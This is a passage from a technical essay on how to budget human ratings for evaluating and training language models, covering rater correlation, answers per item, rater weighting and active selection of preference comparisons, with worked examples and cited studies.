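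Raters may also share errors whose direction nobody knows, perhaps because they all read the same ambiguous instructions. If any two answers in the whole collection have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², and the collection can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers. Lee gives the adjusted count, where n₀ is the number needed without correlation:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

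For a win rate of 55%, n₀ is 1,051. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the number of answers needed to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001 no number is enough. The running example is more sensitive because it needs more answers. A correlation of 0.0001 corresponds to a shared shift of about half a percentage point in the observed share. This correlation would raise the number of careful answers from 6,669 to about 20,000, which would cost $120,000, and no number of quick answers would achieve the 2-point margin.

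Lee checked for correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena and found almost none. But people in the Arena rarely use the same prompt, so there was little correlation to detect, and the check couldn't have revealed an error common to voters on all prompts.

Uneven attention also affects how outputs are ranked. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are nearly equal from pairs that are hard because the important difference is hidden, like the invented clause in the rental contract. Both can produce an even split, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because B's advantage over C is easy to see. Most raters prefer A in both of its comparisons. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the model ranks outputs by total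 wins and puts B first, because B has more wins than A. Collecting more of the same comparisons will not change that.

Real votes show signs of such inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models and measured how much of the voting pattern couldn't come from any single set of scores. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations of chance alone. Chance would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time. Xing cautions that combining votes from different people and prompts can create the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that limited attention was the cause.

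## Dividing the budget between more items and more raters

The plans in the previous section gave each item a single answer, but a team can also ask several people about the same item. This spreads the cost of preparing the item over more answers and averages out some of the raters' mistakes, but it leaves less money for new items.

### The best number of answers per item

Suppose K raters judge each of N items and the team averages all their answers. Differences between items average out over the N items, while differences between answers to the same item average out over all N × K answers:

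variance of the average = between-item variance / N + within-item variance / (N × K)

cost = N × (item cost + K × answer cost)

Doubling N halves the variance and doubles the cost, so variance multiplied by cost doesn't depend on N. The best K is the one that makes this product smallest. Only two terms of the product change with K. One is between-item variance × answer cost × K, which grows, and the other is within-item variance × item cost / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

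best K = √[(item cost / answer cost) × (within-item variance / between-item variance)]

In the running example, suppose the two models are tied, and score a preference for A as −1 and for B as +1. Quick raters match the panel 65% of the time, so their average answer is +0.3 on items where the panel prefers B and −0.3 where it prefers A. The between-item variance is 0.3², or 0.09. Single answers have a total variance of 1, which leaves 0.91 within items. An item and a quick answer each cost $1, so the best K is √(0.91 / 0.09), or about 3.

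| Quick answers per item | Items for a 2-point margin | Answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,678 | 26,678 | $53,356 |
| 2 | 14,540 | 29,080 | $43,620 |
| 3 | 10,494 | 31,482 | $41,976 |
| 5 | 7,257 | 36,285 | $43,542 |
| 10 | 4,829 | 48,290 | $53,119 |

Asking three people about each item brings the quick plan within the $50,000 budget. Asking anywhere from two to five keeps the cost within 4% of the minimum.

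Careful answers have variances of 0.64 within items and 0.36 between them, and each costs five times as much as an item. The formula gives 0.6 answers per item, so the team should buy one. That plan costs about $40,000 and is still the cheapest, but now by only 5%. The best number of answers per item rises with the price of an item. If a specialist charged $25 to write each prompt, it would be 16 for quick answers or three for careful ones.

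These savings depend on averaging all the votes. If the team instead took the majority answer from each set of three quick answers, a 2–1 vote would count as much as a 3–0 vote, and reaching the same margin would cost about $50,400.

They also depend on raters making different mistakes. In the earlier example where a confident tone misled quick raters on a quarter of the items, their accuracy was still 65%, but they agreed 68% of the time. That makes the within-item variance 0.64 and the between-item variance 0.36, so the best K falls from 3 to 1 and the quick plan costs $53,356 again. To choose K, a team therefore needs to know how often its raters agree as well as how accurate they are.

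### A small pool of raters

The formula treats every answer as if it came from a new person. In practice a few dozen people often do all the work, and their personal habits don't average out as the team adds items. If R raters share the work equally, the rater component of the variance is divided by R:

variance of the average = item / N + rater / R + (rater-by-item + repeat-answer) / (N × K)

The invented pilot had variance components of 2.0 for items, 0.5 for raters, and 1.5 for the other two combined. With five raters, the rater term is 0.1, so the 95% margin is at least 0.62 points on the 10-point scale, however many items they judge. The table shows how many ratings the team would need for a margin of 0.2 points, with one rating per item.

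| Raters in the pool | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 50 | 8,489 |
| 100 | 647 |
| 200 | 443 |
| A new rater for every rating | 384 |

Comparisons remove part of this error, because a harsh rater is harsh on both models, but raters can still differ in how much they like one model's style. Suppose careful raters' personal leanings towards A or B have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With ten raters, these leanings alone give the corrected win rate a margin of error of 5.2 points. With 400 raters, that margin falls to 0.8 points, and about 8,000 careful answers, 20 from each person, would reach the team's 2-point target for about $48,000, plus the cost of recruiting and training 400 people.

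None of this applies if the target function is the judgement of the particular people in the pool.

### Studies that favour more items

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to find the better of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes such as harmful and harmless. They proved that with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking majority votes on fewer items.

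In simplified form, the argument is that flips shrink the measured gap between the classifiers, and taking the majority of three labels makes that gap at most 1.5 times larger. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so adding items helps more. The full proof covers only large budgets, but the researchers also calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion smaller cases and found no exception.

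Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing and that the team wants to rank classifiers. They exclude cases where items are expensive or the team needs a precise accuracy figure, and both are true of the running example. They also exclude cases where the raters' errors favour the worse classifier. In those cases, more votes per item can correct a wrong ranking, provided that most raters are right on each item.

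Translation research supports the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators, from pools of seven and six respectively, rated all the translations of each document. The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations by sampling from these ratings. They called a method stable if repeating the evaluation preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly the first time.

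Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents, though a stable ranking could still be wrong in the same way every time. The comparison ignored the cost of documents, and under that assumption the formula would also give one rating per document as the best choice. The study didn't test more than two ratings per document, and its authors warn that the advice may not apply to non-experts.

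The choice of who rated what made a larger difference. For English–German, stability was about twice as high when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. With random assignment, a lenient rater may see more of one system's output. If a team has already collected data that way, it can subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. This helped most in evaluations that hadn't kept the translations of a document together.

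Splitting the work evenly among raters gave more stable results for English–German, but having a few raters do most of it gave more stable results for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to the unusual Chinese data, in which raters disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall. They still recommend an even split, with clear guidelines and training.

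### Studies that favour more raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They fitted statistical models to real ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets, and used them to simulate a large crowd and two AI models. Model A answered just as the crowd did, while model B's answers were slightly distorted. They then varied the number of items and the number of responses per item under a fixed budget, and checked how reliably a test detected that A was better. On several measures, the test kept getting more reliable up to as many as 100 responses per item.

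The disagreement comes largely from the metric. One of the metrics used, mean absolute error, is the average distance between the model's mean rating of an item and the human mean rating. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and model A's ratings are correct on average while model B's are half a point too high. With one rating per item from the crowd and from each model, A's average error is 1.13 and B's is 1.20, because random variation in the ratings masks most of B's bias. With 25 ratings per item from each, the errors are 0.23 and 0.51. If the crowd gives 2,500 ratings in total, the gap between the models is about three standard errors with one rating per item and nine with 25, although the 25-rating design covers only 100 items.

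A win rate doesn't have this problem, because the errors on individual items cancel out in the average. Homan and colleagues themselves found that more items worked better than more raters for a metric that counts the items on which one model is closer to the crowd than the other.

Two features of the simulations probably exaggerate the value of extra raters. First, each model also gave K responses per item, so some of the improvement came from running the models more often, which costs far less than asking more people. Second, B's faults were spread over all the items, so a small set was enough to reveal them. A real model may fail only on certain kinds of prompt, such as questions about rental contracts, and a test with 100 items could easily miss those failures.

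Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to answers in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". For every dataset, they needed at most 1,000 answers to detect a difference between models on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient set of answers almost always used more than ten raters per item. A team that needs a particular metric may need many more answers than the metric that requires the fewest.

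Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), write in the blog post *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items usually help a team test whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters help it capture the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for either purpose.

The case for many raters is strongest when the goal is to estimate the distribution of opinion on each item. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) give the expected squared error of an estimate from K independent answers as 1 minus the sum of the squared true shares, all divided by K, which doesn't depend on the number of items. If 55% of the public prefers one answer about the rental contract, estimating that share to within 10 points takes about 95 people, and judgements of other contracts don't help unless a model can generalise from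 them.

### Keeping track of who answered

These simulations drew each item's answers independently, as if nobody judged more than one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dropping that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings either by drawing raters separately for each item or by keeping each person's answers together, so that a harsh rater stayed harsh across many items.

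This comparison used two datasets. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the toxicity dataset, groups of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments. The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to detect a model with 20% of its answers randomly altered. Accuracy here means matching the most common human answer.

| Dataset and metric | Answers needed, raters drawn separately for each item | Answers needed, raters kept together |
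|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

When the researchers altered 30% of the answers instead, the budget for toxicity accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The fivefold increases are rough because the study tested widely spaced budgets, such as 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. The true increase in the table's first row could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times.

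The rater term predicts this direction, so the 1,000-answer budget in *Forest vs Tree* is probably too low for a team whose raters each judge many items. The DICES accuracy result also resembles the error floor in the invented pilot, where a small pool of raters was not enough, however many ratings they gave.

The study found exceptions to the rule that more items are better than more raters per item for majority-vote accuracy. With raters drawn separately, accuracy was best with one answer per item on toxic comments, but with 20 on DICES and 100 on D3code, a collection of potentially offensive texts that people in 21 countries rated. A single answer is a poor guide to the majority view when opinion is closely divided.

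The target function should determine the metric, and the metric should determine K, the number of answers per item. A team that wants a win rate can use the formula and will usually need only a few answers per item. A team that wants to know whether a model predicts how divided people are will probably need dozens. Choosing a metric because it reaches statistical significance with fewer answers would mean measuring something other than what the team wanted to know.

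### Relabelling training data

In training, both the variety of the items and the accuracy of their labels matter, because the team wants a model that judges new items well. The majority of three quick answers has a flip rate of 28%, which makes it worth 2.1 single answers by the classical bound from the previous section. If items are free, it is therefore better to collect one answer on each of three new items. If items cost money to prepare, the majority of three becomes better value once each item costs more than about $0.79 with quick raters or $8.50 with careful ones.

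Actual learning algorithms can depart from this rule, and experiments have had mixed results. As Dorner and Hardt recount, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in 2008 that for some decision trees, which sort items by a series of yes-or-no questions, many labels per item worked better than single labels on more items when the labels were very noisy. Lin, Mausam and Weld found in 2014 that the benefit of relabelling depended on the subject and on the learning algorithm's settings. In 2021, Chen, Yu and Bowman found that single labels on more items worked better for adapting modern language models when the noise was realistic.

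The difference probably arises because wrong labels affect a decision tree more than they affect a pretrained language model. A decision tree can divide its data into such small groups that one wrong label determines a prediction. Pretraining already gives a language model a good deal of information about the texts, so scattered errors have less influence.

Relabelling can still be worthwhile if the labels are noisy enough. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) was motivated by poker. The better of two hands may lose because of cards nobody has seen yet, so the result of one game is an unreliable label. The researchers added controlled amounts of noise to a standard set of handwritten digits and found that as the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable than adding new ones. One strategy they propose is to start with few labels per example and increase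 the number as training proceeds.

The best mix of labels also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared mixtures of weak and better labels at budgets from $5 to $4,097. When weak labels cost one cent each, the best mixture for one training method relied almost entirely on them up to a budget of $1,025, but used none at $4,097. When they cost 50 cents each, the best mixture had already switched to better labels by $1,025. Additional weak labels presumably stop helping once the model has learned what it can from them.

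Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, measured how extra labels affect accuracy when the items stay the same. They trained five language models on three datasets, using between 1 and 100 human labels per item. In two datasets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third, which of two explanations is more plausible. The average difference between the best and worst accuracy was 17.7 and 10.6 percentage points on the first two datasets but only 3.1 on the third, where two of the models did best with just three labels.

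The experiment doesn't show that a team should pay for more labels per item, because it didn't compare that with buying new items. The labels used for testing also seem to have come from the same 1 to 100 answers. If so, some of the improvement came from a more accurate test rather than a better model.

A team that collects several labels per item has to decide whether to combine them before training. Dorner and Hardt cite work that found it better to keep the labels separate when raters often disagreed, and other work that found majority votes safer when the model's assumptions are wrong.

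### Extra raters for contested items

The team can give some items more raters than others. One simple method is to ask two people and bring in a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as a majority of three, but with quick raters it takes an average of 2.46 answers per item instead of 3, or 18% fewer. However, the team has to wait for the first two answers before ordering the third.

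*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used simulations with 15,000 labels to test a method that stops collecting labels for an image once the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. With this method, the same budget covered about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another.

Predicting disagreement is harder. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to estimate from a text alone how much people's ratings of its offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity would vary. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. The models identified texts that raters agreed on but underestimated disagreement over the most divisive ones. On an index of opposing opinions from 0 to 1, they scored texts with a true value near 1 at about 0.4. The researchers suggest assigning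 more raters to texts likely to divide opinion.

Even perfect predictions of how much raters will disagree on each item may do little to make an overall average more precise. The best allocation gives each item a number of raters proportional to the standard deviation of its answers. If half the items split people 50–50 and the other half 90–10, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the evenly split items should get five raters for every three on the others. This reduces the within-item part of the variance by only 6% compared with an equal split of raters. The reduction is about 31% if the other half split 99–1 instead, so the method is most useful when raters nearly all agree on many of the items.

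When some items have more raters than others, pooling all the answers also gives those items too much weight in the average. Suppose people choose B in 50% of the answers on contested items and 90% of the answers on the others, with equally many items of each kind. The correct average is 70%, but pooling the answers at the 5-to-3 ratio gives 65%. Averaging within each item first, then across items, avoids this error.

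### Weighting raters by reliability

When raters differ in accuracy, weighting their votes equally wastes information. If their errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is ln((1 − e) / e), where e is the rater's error rate. This gives 0.62 for a quick rater and 1.39 for a careful one, so one careful vote outweighs two quick ones but not three.

The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates the error rates without knowing the correct answers:

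1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the correct answer.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

This works because accurate raters agree with others more often. If errors are independent and favour neither answer, then for any two raters with error rates e₁ and e₂, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of two others 59% of the time, and those two agree with each other 54.5% of the time. The three products are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09, so (1 − 2e₁)² is 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.09, or 0.36. If raters do better than chance, 1 − 2e₁ is 0.6, and rater 1 is right 80% of the time.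 MACE, a related method from 2013, treats each answer as either genuine or a guess, and estimates how often each rater guesses.

The benefit of weighting answers depends on how much raters differ in accuracy. Suppose a comparison is nearly tied. If half the answers come from people who are right 80% of the time and half from people who are right 65% of the time, weighting helps as much as collecting 11% more answers. If half come from people who are right 90% of the time and half from people who choose at random, it helps as much as doubling the number of answers.

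Weighting raters by reliability conflicts with the advice to buy one answer per item, because agreement between raters can't be measured if they never judge the same item. A team can solve this by giving every rater a small shared set of items, but a very small set gives imprecise estimates. With 20 shared items and known correct answers, a measured match rate of 65% is uncertain by about 21 percentage points in either direction.

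Raters who share a misconception are a more serious problem. On items like the rental contract, where most hurried raters are wrong, the method treats their answer as correct and gives less weight to anyone who noticed the invented clause. The team can avoid this mistake by estimating raters' reliability on items the panel has judged. If the target is public opinion, though, the team shouldn't give people less weight for disagreeing with the majority, because that would push the estimate towards the majority view.

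## Choosing which outputs people should judge

A team estimating a win rate should draw its items at random, because a sample of close contests would push the estimate towards 50%. The comparisons used to train a reward model don't have to be representative, so a team can choose the ones likely to teach the model the most, a method called active selection. In some experiments it has cut the number of labels needed by a factor of ten, and in others it has done no better than choosing at random.

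### Diminishing returns from ordinary comparisons

Selecting outputs for people to judge is attractive because adding ordinary comparisons helps less and less. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, then used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels and scored the chosen answers. The improvement over an average answer rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

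On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons takes ten times as many added comparisons as going from 3,000 to 30,000, but improves the answers 11% less. The researchers liken this to drawing random numbers from a bell curve and keeping the largest. The more you have already drawn, the longer you can expect to wait for a larger one.

The exact formula is uncertain because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest reward model. Growth proportional to √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But no people took part, and all the answers came from one fixed model. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when a team chooses its comparisons as it goes.

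Adding more data can make a model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell when researchers increased the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They concluded that good prompts are scarce.

### How active selection works

A typical method repeats five steps:

1. The current language model writes several outputs for a prompt.
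2. An ensemble, which is a group of reward models with different random starting points, predicts how likely people are to prefer one output to the other in each pair.
3. A rater judges the pair on which the ensemble's predictions differ most.
4. The team updates the ensemble with the answer, and often updates the language model too.
5. The process starts again with a new prompt.

The ensemble is useful because a prediction of 50% can mean two things. People may be evenly split, or the reward model may not have learned which output they prefer. Another answer can reduce the uncertainty that comes from what the model hasn't learned (epistemic uncertainty), but not the uncertainty that comes from randomness in people's answers (aleatoric uncertainty).

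Suppose an ensemble of four reward models scores two pairs of outputs. One pair is two almost identical greetings. The other is the two answers about the rental contract, where the second answer is plainer but correct.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the panel prefers the second output | Average | Variance | Average after a reliable rater picks the second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 48%, 50%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 0.0002 | 50.04% |
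| Rental contract answers | 10%, 20%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 0.125 | 75% |

On the rental contract, two members of the ensemble might have learned to reward a confident layout and the other two to reward correct citations. When the rater picks the second answer, the team can weight each member by the probability it gave to that choice. The weights become 5%, 10%, 40% and 45%, which raises the average prediction for the second answer to 75%. The same choice on the greetings changes almost nothing. Real systems usually retrain the members for the same purpose instead of reweighting them.

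The ensemble learns less from a less reliable rater. If the answer came from one of the running example's quick raters, who have a flip rate of 0.35, the average for the rental contract should move only to 57.5%.

A simpler rule, called uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It would treat these two pairs as equally good choices. Some comparisons are much closer to a coin toss than others, and the rule tends to pick them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suggest that this is why it often fails with human preferences.

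This may seem to contradict the earlier result that comparisons of equally good outputs carry the most information about the gap between their scores. When the remaining uncertainty is small, the information expected from one answer is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) × variance of the estimated gap

where p is the chance that people prefer the first output. Among pairs whose gaps are equally uncertain, the closest one is the best to ask about. But once the ensemble is sure that two outputs are equally good, the variance is near zero and another answer is almost worthless.

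### A tenfold gain with simulated raters

The most striking result in favour of selection comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026), which compared four ways of training a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Updates | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the answers are in | Two random outputs |
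| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | After every 25,600 answers | Two random outputs |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 answers | Two random outputs from 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every 64 answers | The pair from 16 outputs with the most disagreement |

Sixteen outputs make 120 possible pairs. To choose between them, the researchers attached 100 small networks to one reward model and picked the pair for which the networks' predictions had the highest variance. They kept part of each network at its random starting values throughout training so that the predictions would stay varied where data were scarce. The networks increased the reward model's size by less than 5%.

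One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of outputs with the least disagreement was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Part of this gain came from collecting comparisons of fresh outputs throughout training, which let the online method do much better than the offline one even when it chose pairs at random. The online method also needed a small positive amount added to every training signal, to prevent the common problem of online training improving a model for a while and then ruining it. Selecting pairs for their information improved the results further, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for how many labels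 this saved.

Asghari and colleagues also projected that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training, a thousandfold gain. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate against the starting model:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a is the number at which the curve crosses 50%, where the trained model is no better than the starting one. The exponent b sets how fast the model improves, because each doubling of n divides the share of losses by 2^b.

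The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. It is also very sensitive to the exponent b. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 comparisons, reaching a thousandfold at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, so the projection would fail if either levelled off below that.

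The "human" answers in this study came from another reward model, which Google had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, this simulator calculated a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and used it to draw an answer at random. Its answers were therefore noisy on close pairs, as people's are. But the noise had exactly the form that the new reward model assumed, and every answer reflected the same stable preferences.

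Real raters are less consistent than that. They also take longer over some pairs than others, whereas the simulator's answers all take the same effort. The study therefore can't show whether people would judge the selected pairs more slowly or less reliably. The final win rates also came from the simulator, so a method would have scored well by matching any bias the simulator had. For example, if the simulator favoured confident answers about rental contracts whether or not they were correct, a model trained with the most efficient method would have learned to write them soonest.

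### Preferring large gaps in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, reached a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. The researchers had 30 open models answer each prompt. An ensemble estimated each answer's score and a plausible range around it, a selection rule picked two answers, and a language model judged which was better. They then trained the ensemble on the new labels before the next batch of prompts.

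The researchers used the resulting datasets to train reward models and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for six of the nine rules they compared. The fine-tuning column averages four tests, and the last column uses RewardBench 2. The researchers disregarded differences smaller than 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the last column.

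| Rule | Pair it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One answer that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
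| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small model of the same family | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the rule that selected for uncertainty did worse than choosing at random. The two rules that selected for large gaps, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling, produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data can be enough. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset.

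Direct preference optimisation makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. If both answers are good, the model learns little from the difference and may become less likely to write an acceptable answer. If the rejected answer is clearly bad, training steers the model away from an answer it should avoid.

DeltaQwen's result suggests that some human judgements may not be worth paying for. The rule uses no labels, because it assumes that the larger model wrote the better answer. When the gap in quality is that large, a person's verdict is easy to predict. But the rule produced by far the worst reward model in the table, and it did much less well when the researchers fine-tuned with two other methods. It also couldn't help a team whose raters have to decide something that model size doesn't predict, such as how blunt legal advice should be.

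The one-sixth figure covers labels but leaves out the computing needed for thirty models to answer every prompt, which the researchers acknowledge was expensive. As in the DeepMind study, no human raters took part.

### Why the rules choose different pairs

The rules disagree because they serve different purposes. Suppose the ensemble has estimated the gap in score for four pairs, with these plausible ranges:

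| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible gap | Chance that people prefer the first output | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 45–55% | Closest to 50% |
| X | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 27–88% | Most uncertain outcome |
| Y | 3.0 | 1.2 to 4.8 | 77–99% | Most uncertain gap |
| Z | 5.0 | 4.7 to 5.3 | 99.1–99.5% | Largest plausible gap |

A reward model mainly has to predict which output is better, and that is seriously uncertain only for pair X. The size of the gap is more uncertain in pair Y, but the first output is better even at the smallest plausible gap. The reward model would learn very little from pair Z, but that pair is useful for direct fine-tuning because it contains a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid.

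Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn the reasoning about pair X into a rule for choosing which pairs to label when the number of labels is limited. For each pair, they subtract the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty on either side of it, then request a judgement on the pair with the largest result. Pair X scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, pair W scores 0.2, and the other two have negative scores because their winners are already clear.

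Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. For example, if there are 100 unrelated pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1, a standard method designed to measure every gap equally well needs a number of labels proportional to 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule stops collecting labels for the easy pairs early, so its total is proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the contrast between them is meaningful.

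Under this rule, very close pairs can use up most of the labels. If the smallest gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, that pair alone would need a number of labels proportional to 10,000, to settle a preference that people barely have. The guarantee also assumes that there are no exact ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found people's "slightly better" judgements so inconsistent that it left them out when testing models. A team could avoid spending too many labels on close pairs by limiting how many times it asks about any one pair.

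Near-ties are more useful for ranking a fixed list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and paired them in rounds, choosing pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. At 2,500 comparisons, each item appears about 50 times, and every result helps to place it in the ranking. The method therefore suits ranking chatbots better than reward modelling, where most outputs appear only once.

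### Tests with human answers

The evidence is weaker when the labels come from people. Gleave and Irving used comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected for its summarisation project. They estimated that 100,000 such comparisons, at five minutes each, take over four years of full-time work, so needing fewer could save a lot of effort. They tested four ways of choosing 4,096 comparisons to learn from: random selection, uncertainty sampling and two methods that used an ensemble. Neither uncertainty sampling nor the ensemble methods did significantly better than random selection.

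To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They think this is because the members all began as copies of one pretrained language model and differed only in the final layer, so they tended to make the same mistakes. They also note that the ensemble was used to select from existing outputs, and that selection might work better if a model could write new ones for the purpose.

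*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested ways of selecting comparisons on simulated robots, with a budget of 60 comparisons. When a computer supplied the labels, a rule based on expected information beat random selection for most of the uncertainty-estimation methods tested. Rules based on disagreement or on how close the predicted preference was to 50% didn't help the two best methods. When crowdworkers supplied the labels, none of the methods did better with selected comparisons than with random ones.

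Zhao and Jun had more success when they replayed human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset in batches of 50. Reward models trained on the labels their rule selected predicted unseen preferences more accurately than those trained on labels selected at random or by four other methods. They also chose better answers from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some of these differences could have been due to chance. The researchers trained only the final layer of each reward model, which makes uncertainty easier to estimate than training the whole network does. They don't know how much the improvement would matter for a language model trained with these rewards.

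All three studies used answers that people had already given. These answers include real human noise, but they can't show whether raters would slow down or tire if every question were difficult.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that their rule for selecting comparisons gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random selection, though their labels came from models rather than people. They repeatedly fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own latest outputs. The rule favoured prompts on which the model was unsure and pairs of outputs with a large predicted gap, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help on one small model, where random selection sometimes caused a collapse in general ability.

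Oh and colleagues think a modern model's own outputs are informative enough that choosing among them at random works well. This may also explain the contrast with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the answers came from 30 models of very different ability. Such a varied pool contains more large gaps between answers, so a rule that selects for them has more to choose from.

Because the evidence is mixed, a team should test selection on its own data before relying on it. The team can fill half of an early batch with selected pairs and half with random ones, train a reward model on each half, and compare the two models on a separate random sample that the panel has judged.

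### Waiting, hard pairs and old data

Random pairs can all go to raters at once, but active selection needs answers from one round to choose the pairs for the next. Asghari and colleagues updated their model after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 comparisons would take 313 rounds. If each comparison took 224 seconds, as in the earlier cost estimate, 64 people working at the same time could finish in about 20 hours, for about $62,000 in wages at $50 an hour. Each minute they spent waiting per round would add $16,700 to the total.

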